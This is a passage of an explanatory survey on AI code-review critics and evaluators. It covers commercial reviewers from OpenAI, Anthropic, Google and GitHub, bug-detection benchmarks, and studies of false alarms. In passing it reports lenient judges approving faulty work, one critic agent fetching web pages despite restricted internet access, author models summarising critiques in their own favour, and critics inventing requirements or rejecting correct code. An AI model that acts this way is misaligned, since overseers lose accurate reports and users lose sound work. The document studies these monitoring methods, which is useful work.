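| Evaluator that controls stopping | Claude Code's goal command | The user's condition and the conversation | The agent has to keep working |

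### A general reviewer and its prompt

A general reviewer can consist of one model with a short prompt. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run Codex reviews on their own servers, includes such a prompt. OpenAI tells the model that it is reviewing another engineer's change and should look for problems with correctness, performance, security, maintainability or developer experience. The model should report only problems that the pull request introduced and that the author can act on, put severe ones first, and leave out trivial remarks. Each finding needs a short explanation and the exact file and lines, and OpenAI warns the model that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected. The model also has to declare the patch correct or incorrect, briefly justify the verdict and give its confidence from 0 to 1.

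The output must follow a fixed structure so that a program can post it. Every finding has a title of at most 80 characters, an explanation, a location, a confidence score and, in the GitHub version, a priority from 0 to 3. For the booking function, a finding might be titled "Back-to-back bookings clash", point to the line with the two comparisons, and come with the verdict "patch is incorrect".

But in OpenAI's example for GitHub, the script that builds the prompt adds the list of changed files and the patch, not the user's request. The reviewer would have no record that the user had allowed back-to-back bookings unless a comment, commit message or document in the repository mentioned it. It might still flag the comparison, since most booking systems allow back-to-back bookings, but it would have no evidence of what this user wanted. This kind of reviewer is better suited to finding code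 that is wrong by any standard than to deciding whether the agent did what the user asked.

### Several specialists and an aggregator

According to the documentation for Anthropic's Code Review, several agents read the patch and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step checks their findings against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The system then removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports that a separate final agent does this last job.

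The labels distinguish bugs to fix before merging, minor issues, and bugs that were already in the code. By default the agents look for faults that would break the software in use, not for bad formatting or missing tests. A team can change this with a file of review instructions, which every agent in the pipeline receives with the highest priority. One rule suggested in the documentation requires the agents to cite a specific line of source code for any claim about behaviour, so that they don't infer what a function does from its name.

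Claude Code also has a local review command that runs in its own context, separate from the conversation where the agent did the work. At low and medium effort it reports only the findings it is most confident in, and at higher settings it reports more but may include doubtful ones. CriticGPT's length bonus controlled the same tradeoff.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the product in March 2026, reports results from the company's own use of it. The share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

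An engineer who ignores a doubtful finding may never mark it as incorrect, so the 1% figure could understate the share of findings that were wrong. In OpenAI's figures for Codex, by contrast, an ignored comment counts against the reviewer. Comparing "under 1% incorrect" with "46% led to a change" is therefore almost no help in judging which tool is more accurate.

### A critic inside the agent's loop

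A critic model reviews the work of Google's coding agent Jules before the user sees it. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the first version, which read the patch and Jules's description of it in a single pass and could compare the two. It had no tools, so it could not run the code. If it found a fault, it sent the work back to Jules instead of fixing it, and it could review each new patch until it found no more faults.

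In September 2025, Google updated the Jules critic to use more context and to show its reasoning to the user as it worked, according to Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (2025). In January 2026, Google added a separate Planning Critic, which reviews plans before Jules runs any code if they will go ahead without human approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%.

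### A critic from another company

Rubber Duck, a critic in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, reviews a coding model's work using a model from a different company. GitHub (2026) pairs GPT sessions with a Claude critic and Claude sessions with GPT-5.5. The idea is that models from different families are less likely to share blind spots. In GitHub's own evaluation, adding an earlier version of the critic to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the performance gap to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on difficult programming tasks.

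Copilot can call the critic after drafting a plan, after writing complex code, and after writing tests but before running them. Checking the tests at that point could help with the booking function, where both of the agent's tests missed the case that mattered. In one example from GitHub, the critic noticed that new code had stopped writing a stored value that three other files still read, which would have silently broken the screen for confirming email addresses.

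The author model keeps a lot of control in this design. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that Copilot usually skips the critic for small, well-understood changes, although the user can always request a review. An author model that wrongly considers its task simple may therefore go unchecked. The author model also decides what to do with the feedback and gives the user a summary of the critique instead of the full text, so the user has to rely on its account of both the work and the criticism.

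### An evaluator that decides whether the agent may stop

With Claude Code's goal command, a second model decides when the agent's work is finished. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and the agent starts working. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, each time the agent finishes a turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, then judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible, and gives a reason. If the condition is not yet met, the agent continues with the reason as guidance. Otherwise, the goal ends. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends also limiting the number of attempts.

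This evaluator cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only from the conversation. If the booking agent's goal were "all tests pass", the evaluator would read the output of the two tests and correctly find the condition met, even though the function was still wrong. A vague condition may add another risk, since Advani's judges tended to accept the claims of confident agents. Anthropic advises users to choose a measurable end state and specify how the agent should prove it, for example with a test command that exits without an error.

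Anthropic has also described an experimental evaluator with much more access. An engineer there built a system for writing whole applications, in which one agent wrote the code and another clicked through the running program in a browser like a user. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what "done" would mean and how to test it. They set 27 criteria for one stage of a video game editor. The evaluator graded the result of each stage on several measures, and if any fell below a fixed threshold, the stage failed and the work went back to the coding agent.

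At first the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real problems but then judged them minor and approved the work, and it rarely tried unusual cases. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Given the same short request, a single agent without an evaluator built a game that did not respond to the player's input, while the full system built a playable one. This is only one example, and the full system also had a planning agent, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

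The engineer later replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 and moved the evaluator to a single check at the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the newer model could handle reliably alone, but it still helped with the parts at the limit of the model's ability.

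## Which bugs critics find and which they miss

A critic detects a bug only when one of its findings describes that bug, because it can reject a faulty patch for the wrong reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) compares models' explanations with the known faults in cases where the model had rightly rejected buggy code. Across five older models and three sets of problems, the explanations described the right symptom at least 91% of the time but named the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time. Such a critic might correctly report that the code treats back-to-back bookings as clashing, but wrongly blame the order of the function's arguments. An agent acting on that finding would change the wrong part of the code.

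Measuring recall requires a complete list of real bugs, which nobody has for any large program. Researchers therefore count how many known bugs a critic finds, and the result depends heavily on how they learned of those bugs.

| Source of the known bugs | How researchers get them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Someone damages sound code, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT | Planted bugs may not resemble natural mistakes |
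| Raised in review | A reviewer complained and the author fixed the code | Leaves out everything reviewers overlooked |
| Traced back from fixes | Someone fixed a bug later, and researchers look for the change that introduced it | The tracing sometimes blames the wrong change |

### CRBugBench

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from the last two sources. It has 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 from 98 popular open-source repositories and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

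Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that people found before merging. The researchers started with about 1.4 million review threads, filtered out unsuitable ones such as comments by bots, and sampled 8,639. A model then removed comments about style, naming and other things that aren't bugs.

The other half use bugs that people found after merging. The researchers started from pull requests that fixed a reported bug and used the repository's history to find the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines. That change may not have caused the bug, because it may only have tidied the line, so a model checked each match and kept 736 of 1,168. The researchers manually checked 40 bugs from the finished collection and judged 37 to be real and detectable with the material a reviewer would have.

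For each task, the critic gets the repository as it stood at the time, the patch, and the pull request's title and description. Nobody tells it there is a bug. It can search the repository and run code, and it lists its findings from most to least severe. Three models from different companies then vote on whether a finding describes the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 40 reviews.

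The main score counts a bug as found only if it appears among the critic's first five findings, since developers won't read a long list. By this measure, Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found after. The second group is harder, presumably because these bugs had already got past whatever review the pull request received. Opus 5 averaged 71.9% across the two groups, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best Claude model of five months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% and 49.0%, respectively. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

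Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the private repositories. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the patch alone, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the gap. Training may explain some of the rest, since the models could have learned from the open-source projects but not from the private code.

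The researchers restricted internet access so that agents could not look up the eventual fix, but on one task Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages to test a video downloader, which is a little worrying. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' logs found no cheating.

### What made bugs harder to find

The researchers also fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a task relates to detection while holding the other features constant. It gives odds ratios, which are hard to interpret, so the last column below shows what each one implies for a bug that would otherwise have a 50% chance of detection.

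| Feature of the task | Odds ratio | Chance, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Change larger by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.591 | 37% |
| One more kind of change in the pull request, such as tests or configuration | 0.795 | 44% |
| Pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 34% |
| Bug affects usability instead of correct function | 0.454 | 31% |
| Bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
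| Bug is visible in the patch | 2.621 | 72% |

Programming language and repository size made no significant difference. This is compatible with the results on the private repositories. A critic of a small patch in a huge project usually needs only the code near the patch, and it fails when the relevant code is somewhere else.

The result for bug fixes matters for verification passes because fixing bugs is one of the main things people ask coding agents to do. Yang and colleagues suggest that a critic reviewing a fix concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. Their explanation is a guess, and the regression shows associations rather than causes.

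### Persistence and diagnosis

Opus 5 worked for more turns than GPT-5.6 Sol, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. Half of Opus 5's runs lasted at least 35 turns. Half of Sol's runs had finished by turn 17, and only 3.5% reached turn 50. Across all models, the models spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching files, and only 8% running code.

Longer runs probably help critics find more bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, found about 36% of the bugs at the lowest reasoning effort and 57% at the highest, though at 23 times the cost. Asking for a more comprehensive list of findings, still ranked by severity, was cheaper and raised top-five recall by four to six percentage points for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It made almost no difference to Opus 5, which already wrote about six findings per review, compared with about three for Sol.

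Effort doesn't fully explain how many bugs a critic finds, though. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests critics on 265 changes that introduced a security flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws in an average of 1.4 minutes, and Grok 4.6 found 78.1% in 12.6 minutes. MiniMax M3 took 11.5 minutes and found 32.5%. At least one of the agents found the flaw in 91.3% of the changes, so many of the flaws that one agent missed were found by another.

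When critics missed a bug in CRBugBench, they had usually opened the faulty file but noticed nothing wrong or reported a different problem in it. In runs by the six strongest models, the agent opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time, reported something about that file 80.2% of the time, and described the actual bug 56.2% of the time. Opus 5 correctly diagnosed the bug in 75% of runs, but diagnosis was still its main weakness.

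### CR-Bench-v2

Critics did much worse on a second benchmark, which Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe in *CR-Bench-v2*. They built it from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects, with the patches that solved them. For each problem, they looked for the earlier pull request that had introduced the repaired lines. They kept the problem only if they could trace it to exactly one pull request, which left 584 defects. They tested the critics on 174 of these, from the part of SWE-bench that people had checked.

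The critics used GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model reviewed the patch in a single pass, then in a setup called Reflexion, where it reread the patch and its own review to look for bugs it had missed. None of these models could open other files or run code. The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google whose underlying model they did not know.

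The two best systems were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, both with Reflexion, which found 33.7% and 33.0% of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Reflexion increased detection for every model, but the gain was not statistically significant for GPT-5.2, the strongest model in a single pass. With Reflexion, both GPT models found nearly half of the high-severity defects but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones, which fits the pattern in CRBugBench.

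The researchers also counted useful comments, meaning those that identified the known defect or made some other valid point. These scores depended heavily on which model did the judging. GPT-5.4 classified 95.5% of GPT-5-mini's single-pass comments as useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash classified only 36.6% of the same comments as useful. The judges agreed much more closely on whether a critic had found the known defect, putting the detection rate for those reviews between 21.3% and 25.9%. Gemini Code Assist's average of 78% useful comments is therefore doubtful, but its low detection rate is not, because all three judges put it between 7.5% and 8.6%.

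*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the benchmark, reported similar detection rates for GPT-5.2, 27.0% in a single pass and 32.8% with Reflexion. According to the same judge, Reflexion reduced the share of useful comments from 83.6% to 66.1% in that version but increased it in the second. So it is unclear whether asking a critic to look again makes its comments worse.

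### Why one benchmark gives 80% and the other 33%

The obvious difference is the models tested. Opus 5 is much newer and stronger than any model identified in CR-Bench-v2, but both teams tested GPT-5-mini, which allows a rough comparison.

| Critic | Benchmark | Known bugs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | CRBugBench, open source | Found before merging | 79.6% |
| Opus 5 | CRBugBench, open source | Found after merging | 64.2% |
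| GPT-5-mini | CRBugBench, open source | Found before merging | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | CRBugBench, open source | Found after merging | 33.4% |
| GPT-5-mini with Reflexion | CR-Bench-v2 | Found after merging | 33.7% |

The two benchmarks produce nearly the same results when the model and the source of bugs are the same. Most of the difference between their headline numbers comes from using a stronger model and from including bugs that a human reviewer had already spotted.

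The match is partly luck, because the conditions differed in ways that would raise some scores and lower others. In CRBugBench, GPT-5-mini could explore the whole repository, which should have helped it. In CR-Bench-v2 it could not, but it got a second look, and every comment counted instead of only the first five. Counting more comments can raise recall. When the researchers counted Opus 5's first ten findings, its recall on the bugs found before merging rose from 79.6% to 86.0%. The number of comments therefore can't explain CR-Bench-v2's lower scores.

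The selection of defects might have lowered critics' scores. Pereira and colleagues say they removed defects that a reviewer could not have inferred from the code change. But their prompt for this classed a defect as preventable whenever the fix repaired faulty behaviour that an earlier change had introduced, which is a much weaker condition. They also describe no check that the traced pull request caused the defect, and the equivalent check in CRBugBench rejected 37% of the matches. The first paper says the researchers manually verified the smaller set, which may have removed some bad tasks. Any that remained would lower every critic's score, because a critic can't find a bug that isn't in the code it reviews.

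CRBugBench better shows what a current agent can do on an established open-source project. CR-Bench-v2 supports a narrower conclusion, that a late-2025 model reading only the patch misses about two thirds of the bugs that reach users. It also shows that a commercial product can perform far below the best models, so a team can't assume that its reviewer performs as well as the top model on a benchmark.

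Both benchmarks leave out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. A critic might be better or worse at finding those, and scores based on known bugs don't measure the difference.

### Do critics raise the issues that people raise?

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses human review comments, not only those about bugs. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, contains 184 pull requests and 234 comments. The researchers converted each comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes once the complaint is addressed. To score a critic, they had a coding agent revise the patch using the critic's review, then ran the tests.

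Claude Code passed 32.1% of the tests, Devin Review 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. At least one of the four passed in 41.5% of cases. Human reviewers scored 100% because the researchers had kept only the comments that led the coding agent to a passing revision.

The tests are strict, and 82% inspect the source code instead of running it. In one pull request, a human reviewer said a database field's 200-character limit was too short and asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation. It failed because the test checked for the name of the unlimited type. On the 42 tests that did run the code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1%. Codex did so with 324 comments in total, and Claude Code with 1,336.

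The critics also commented more often than human reviewers on unusual inputs and tests, and less often on design, documentation and maintainability. They were best at reproducing human complaints about unusual inputs and incorrect behaviour, while their pass rate for maintainability was between 7.9% and 27.0%. Many of the complaints they missed depended on the project's own conventions. In one project, a reviewer asked the author to detect Google's Colab service the way the rest of the code did, which is obvious to a maintainer but not from the patch.

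A tool can score low on c-CRAB and still write useful comments. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and considered 77 useful. The 38.1% result is more relevant to a verification pass, since a user who asks whether the work is done usually cares more about behaviour than house style.

### What critics tend to miss

The misses in these studies mostly involve something that the patch does not show.

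**Missing functionality.** If an agent leaves out part of the task, no line in the patch is wrong. Suppose the user also wanted cancelled bookings ignored, and the agent forgot. The comparison could be perfect, and a critic that checks the patch line by line would approve it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, with 37 correct patches and 34 patches that each had a piece deliberately removed. The missing piece might be an import the code needs, the body of a function, or one branch of the logic. A missing branch is probably the hardest to notice, because the program still runs. In one real case, the missing code dealt with Python treating the number 1 and the value "true" as equal, and the official test failed without it.

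**Behaviour across files.** A correct change can break code elsewhere or leave it inconsistent with the change. If the calendar page has its own overlap check, it might still show back-to-back bookings as a clash after the function is fixed. To catch this, the critic has to know that the other check exists. Yang and colleagues analysed failed CRBugBench reviews and found that catching many of the missed bugs required reasoning about the whole repository or knowing how an external library or protocol behaves.

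Code may work in a test and fail when many people use it at once. For example, two customers might request the same room at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before it saves either, it finds no clash and books the room twice, even though its overlap function gives the right answer each time.

**Unstated intent.** A critic can't check code against requirements that nobody wrote down. GPT-5.2 found none of the seven defects in CR-Bench-v2 that concerned requirements or features, although seven is too few to conclude much. Written descriptions of intent can also mislead a critic. In one CRBugBench task on Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the pull request's description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved it. In another task, on the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed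 the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

The Selenium case is a concern for verification passes because the same model usually writes both the code and its description. If the booking agent added the comment "back-to-back bookings are allowed" above its wrong comparison, a critic might be less likely to notice the bug.

### Asking a specific question

A critic may also miss a bug it knows enough to find. *The Bug That Shipped*, a March 2026 blog experiment by Vagabond Research, had five models write code for ten common situations in which programs fail in production, then had each review its own code in the same session. The models mentioned the critical production failure in 13% of 3,000 trials, but explained it every time when asked directly what would happen under the relevant condition.

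In one task, models reviewed a function that retries failed requests to another service, waiting one second, then two, then four. If the service goes down, thousands of clients can retry in synchronised waves and prevent it from recovering. The usual fix is to make each wait slightly random. In open-ended reviews, the models noticed the problem between 4% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once, they all described the waves and recommended random waits.

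Another task was a scheduler for recurring jobs. The models added a lock to stop two parts of the program from interfering with each other, but this kind of lock works only within one copy of the program. If a company ran two copies, both would run every job, so customers could pay twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in their own reviews, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time.

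In the third case, the review was plainly false. The code loaded an entire database table into memory before writing any of it to a file, but the review praised it for handling the rows one at a time. When the author asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the program would need about 500 gigabytes of memory and would crash.

One author ran this test on ten situations of their own choosing, and nobody appears to have replicated it. A direct question also gives away much of the answer, as the author concedes. For example, "What happens with two copies running?" includes the condition that the critic had failed to think of. The 100% therefore shows that the models can work out the consequences of a condition they are given, but not that they can find the bug themselves. It also doesn't measure how often the same questions would lead to complaints about code that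 handles the condition properly.

Academic researchers have measured similar effects, but not quite this one. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* includes a test of whether a reviewer can use a missing item once someone has named it. General encouragement has small effects, as with the request for comprehensive findings in CRBugBench and the second look in CR-Bench-v2, which added 3 to 13 points depending on the model and the judge. More specific guidance may help more, as it apparently did for FaithDetector, though that system checked reports instead of code.

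The original booking bug is easy by CRBugBench's standards. The change is tiny and affects only one file, and the wrong comparison is visible in the patch. A current critic given the user's request would have a good chance of finding it.

Turning each requirement in the request into a question could further improve the critic's chances of finding bugs. This would also work for the cancelled bookings, because the user mentioned them, but it would not produce a question about two customers booking at the same moment. To cover cases like that, someone has to supply a list of conditions that matter in this kind of software, such as simultaneous requests, several copies of the program running at once and very large tables.

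## False alarms and what a verdict is worth

The tendency to invent bugs, already a problem for CriticGPT, also leads critics to reject code that is entirely correct.

### Over-correction

Over-correction is a model's tendency to reject correct code and suggest needless changes. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) measured it in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave each model a written requirement and a correct Python function and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The more than 700 problems came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming exercises, and QuixBugs is a small set of algorithms with known defects and corrected versions.

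On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct functions when it only had to answer yes or no. It rejected 78.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 89.0% when it also had to fix any function it rejected.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the same two researchers extended the experiment to five models and added a buggy version of every function, so that they could count false acceptances too. The table gives the share of correct functions that each model rejected. (The paper calls these false negatives.)

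| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

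All five models raised more false alarms with the longest prompt, including on QuixBugs. Asking for an explanation but no fix made GPT-4o and Llama much worse, but it made Mistral reject fewer correct functions on all three benchmarks.

The longest prompt reduced false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP, but it also caused many more false alarms. On MBPP, GPT-4o's false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none while its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught.

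In the longest prompt, the model had to answer yes or no before it wrote any explanation, so the written reasoning can't have caused the extra rejections. More likely, a prompt that describes what to do after a "no" makes "no" seem like the expected answer. If so, the effect may be weaker in current models that reason at length before they answer.

The exact percentages are shaky, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval with the simplest prompt was 47.6% in 2025 and 26.2% in 2026, although the researchers, model and benchmark were the same. Some requirements also allow more than one reading, so a model can reject the benchmark's solution for a defensible reason.

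### Why judges object to sound code

The researchers sorted the reasons the five models gave for 4,190 false alarms. In 48.2%, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a boundary error, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

A critic could raise several of these objections to a correct booking function that uses "less than" in both comparisons. It might insist that one comparison should be "less than or equal", reporting a boundary error that doesn't exist. It might also reject the function for accepting a booking that ends before it starts, though the user never asked for that check.

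In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge whether about 2,700 Java and Python functions matched their descriptions. They used the functions' tests to determine the correct verdicts and had people examine the models' mistakes by hand. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama. GPT-4 Turbo was the best judge, but it rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. It approved 50% of the incorrect Java functions and 35% of the incorrect Python ones.

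The researchers then read 15 false alarms and 15 false acceptances from each model. In 33% of the false alarms, the judge had made something up, either criticising a statement that was not in the function or complaining that the function lacked something it had. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood the code. In a few, the judge was right, because the function had a bug that its tests had missed.

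The judge overlooked a bug in 37% of the false acceptances and lacked enough context about the surrounding code in 32%. Another 27% came from descriptions too vague to settle what the function should do. These percentages combine results from eight models, some of which could barely do the task, so they are a weak guide to the errors current models make.

In another experiment, the researchers took 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had both approved and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Both models also rejected at least 88% of versions in which the researchers had planted a bug, but a model that rejects so many harmless edits will catch some bugs by accident.

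GPT-4 Turbo rejected human-written code especially often, including about 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests. People also wrote the reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP, so the false-alarm rates on those benchmarks may be higher than the rate for a critic checking an agent's code. But GPT-4 Turbo may have rejected the human-written functions more often only because they solved harder problems.

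### Running the proposed fix

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* also tests a remedy that uses the model's own fix. When a model rejects a function and supplies a corrected one, a program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement.

If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, and the program changes the verdict to an approval. It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the program falls back on the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, at most twice.

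Averaged over the five models, this cut false alarms from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose by less than two percentage points on either benchmark. The result overstates how useful the method would be in practice, though, because the program had the tests that come with the benchmark's correct solutions, and a user with tests that good would have little need for the critic.

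Rewording the prompt takes less work. Jin and Chen had the models describe what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval fell from 47.6% to 14.6%. Another prompt had the models list the obligations in the requirement and check each one, much like turning a user's request into a list of questions. That helped in most cases but raised GPT-4o's false alarms on MBPP from 36.3% to 51.7%. The experiment used only correct code, so a prompt that made the models approve everything would have scored best, and the results can't show whether the new prompts let more bugs through.

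### Newer judges on real patches

The over-correction studies tested models that are now old, on short exercises instead of real patches. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests that the problem persisted in some newer models, though judging definitions of software terms is quite different from judging code. Most of the models rejected correct definitions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, accepting 74.6% of them, but it also seemed to accept false ones too readily.

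The closest evidence on code comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Li collected patches for 250 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench. The patches came from 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that developers have run with many models. Each judge saw the repository's name, the reported problem and the patch, and had to write a short rationale before its verdict. It could not open other files or run anything. The table shows the judges' median error rates across the 35 agents, measured against the benchmark's tests.

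| Judge | Faulty patches approved | Sound patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

These judges were mostly too lenient, the opposite of over-correction. The difference could come from the newer models, the order of rationale and verdict, or the code being judged. Unlike a ten-line exercise, where a bug is visible on the page, a real patch can fail because of code the judge never saw.

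Some of the false alarms in the table may be correct objections. Li had GPT-5.5 examine 175 patches that passed the tests but that most of the judges had rejected, with the maintainers' fix for comparison. It agreed with the judges on 86 (49%). GPT-5.5 may share the judges' biases, and no person has yet checked these patches, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from well below the table's figures to about the same.

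An objection can also count as false only because the benchmark's standard is looser than the critic's. Li also tested judges on customer-service conversations from tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used. GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful conversations. One of the written policies forbids an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so in every conversation. The benchmark's grader checks only the final database, so breaking this rule doesn't affect the grade. Nearly a third of Sol's rejections of Claude's successful conversations cited the rule. Whether those rejections were false alarms depends on whether the business cares about the rule.

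### What a pass or a flag tells the user

A user wants to know how likely the work is to be sound once the critic has approved it. That depends on both the critic's error rates and how often the author model gets things right.

Let q be the share of completion claims that are sound, r the critic's recall on faulty work, and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound work that it flags. Sound work passes with probability 1 − f, so sound work that passes makes up q(1 − f) of the total. Faulty work slips through with probability 1 − r, which adds (1 − q)(1 − r). Therefore

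chance that passed work is sound = q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)(1 − r)].

The same reasoning gives

chance that flagged work is faulty = (1 − q)r / [(1 − q)r + qf].

The table assumes r = 0.6 and f = 0.2, which is close to GPT-6 Sol's performance on Li's patches. It covers 1,000 completion claims from a weaker author model, whose work is sound 70% of the time, and 1,000 from a stronger one, whose work is sound 95% of the time.

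| | Author right 70% of the time | Author right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work passed | 560 | 760 |
| Faulty work passed | 120 | 20 |
| Faulty work flagged | 180 | 30 |
| Sound work flagged | 140 | 190 |
| Chance that passed work is sound | 82% | 97% |
| Chance that flagged work is faulty | 56% | 14% |

The critic is equally good in both columns, but its flags go from mostly right with the weaker coding model to wrong six times out of seven with the better one. This is because the better model makes fewer mistakes for the critic to catch and produces more correct work that it can wrongly flag. Someone who switches to a better coding model and keeps the same critic may mistakenly conclude that the critic has got worse.

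The 97% also deserves some suspicion, because 95% of the work was sound before the critic looked at it. Odds show the critic's contribution more clearly. With these error rates, a pass always doubles the odds that the work is sound, and a flag always triples the odds that it is faulty. For the stronger author, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

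Higher recall barely helps with this. Even a critic that caught every fault but still flagged 20% of the sound work would be right in only 21% of its flags on the stronger author's work. To be right half the time at a recall of 0.6, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 3%. Adding a second checker might help if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

In an extreme case, GPT-4o with the longest prompt caught practically every bug on MBPP but rejected 87.9% of the correct functions. If 70% of patches were sound, 33% of those it flagged would be faulty, compared with 30% of all patches. A pass would be strong evidence that a patch was sound, but only about 8 or 9 patches in 100 would get one.

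This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks where every patch contains a known bug, so a critic's precision there will usually be higher than in a project where most patches are fine. A critic can also flag a faulty patch but describe the wrong fault, so the 56% and 14% overestimate how often its comments are right.

### When a comment is worth making

How often a flag has to be right depends on what is at stake. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for OpenAI's code reviewer, according to which the value of a comment is

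chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that catching a bug now saves 60 minutes of work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. These numbers are invented for illustration. If p is the chance that the comment is right, the comment saves an average of 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 70p − 15 minutes, which is zero when p is about 21%.

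By this measure, each flag from the critic in the table saves about 24 minutes on average with the weaker author model but wastes about 5 minutes with the stronger one. The critic breaks even when the author model is right about 92% of the time.

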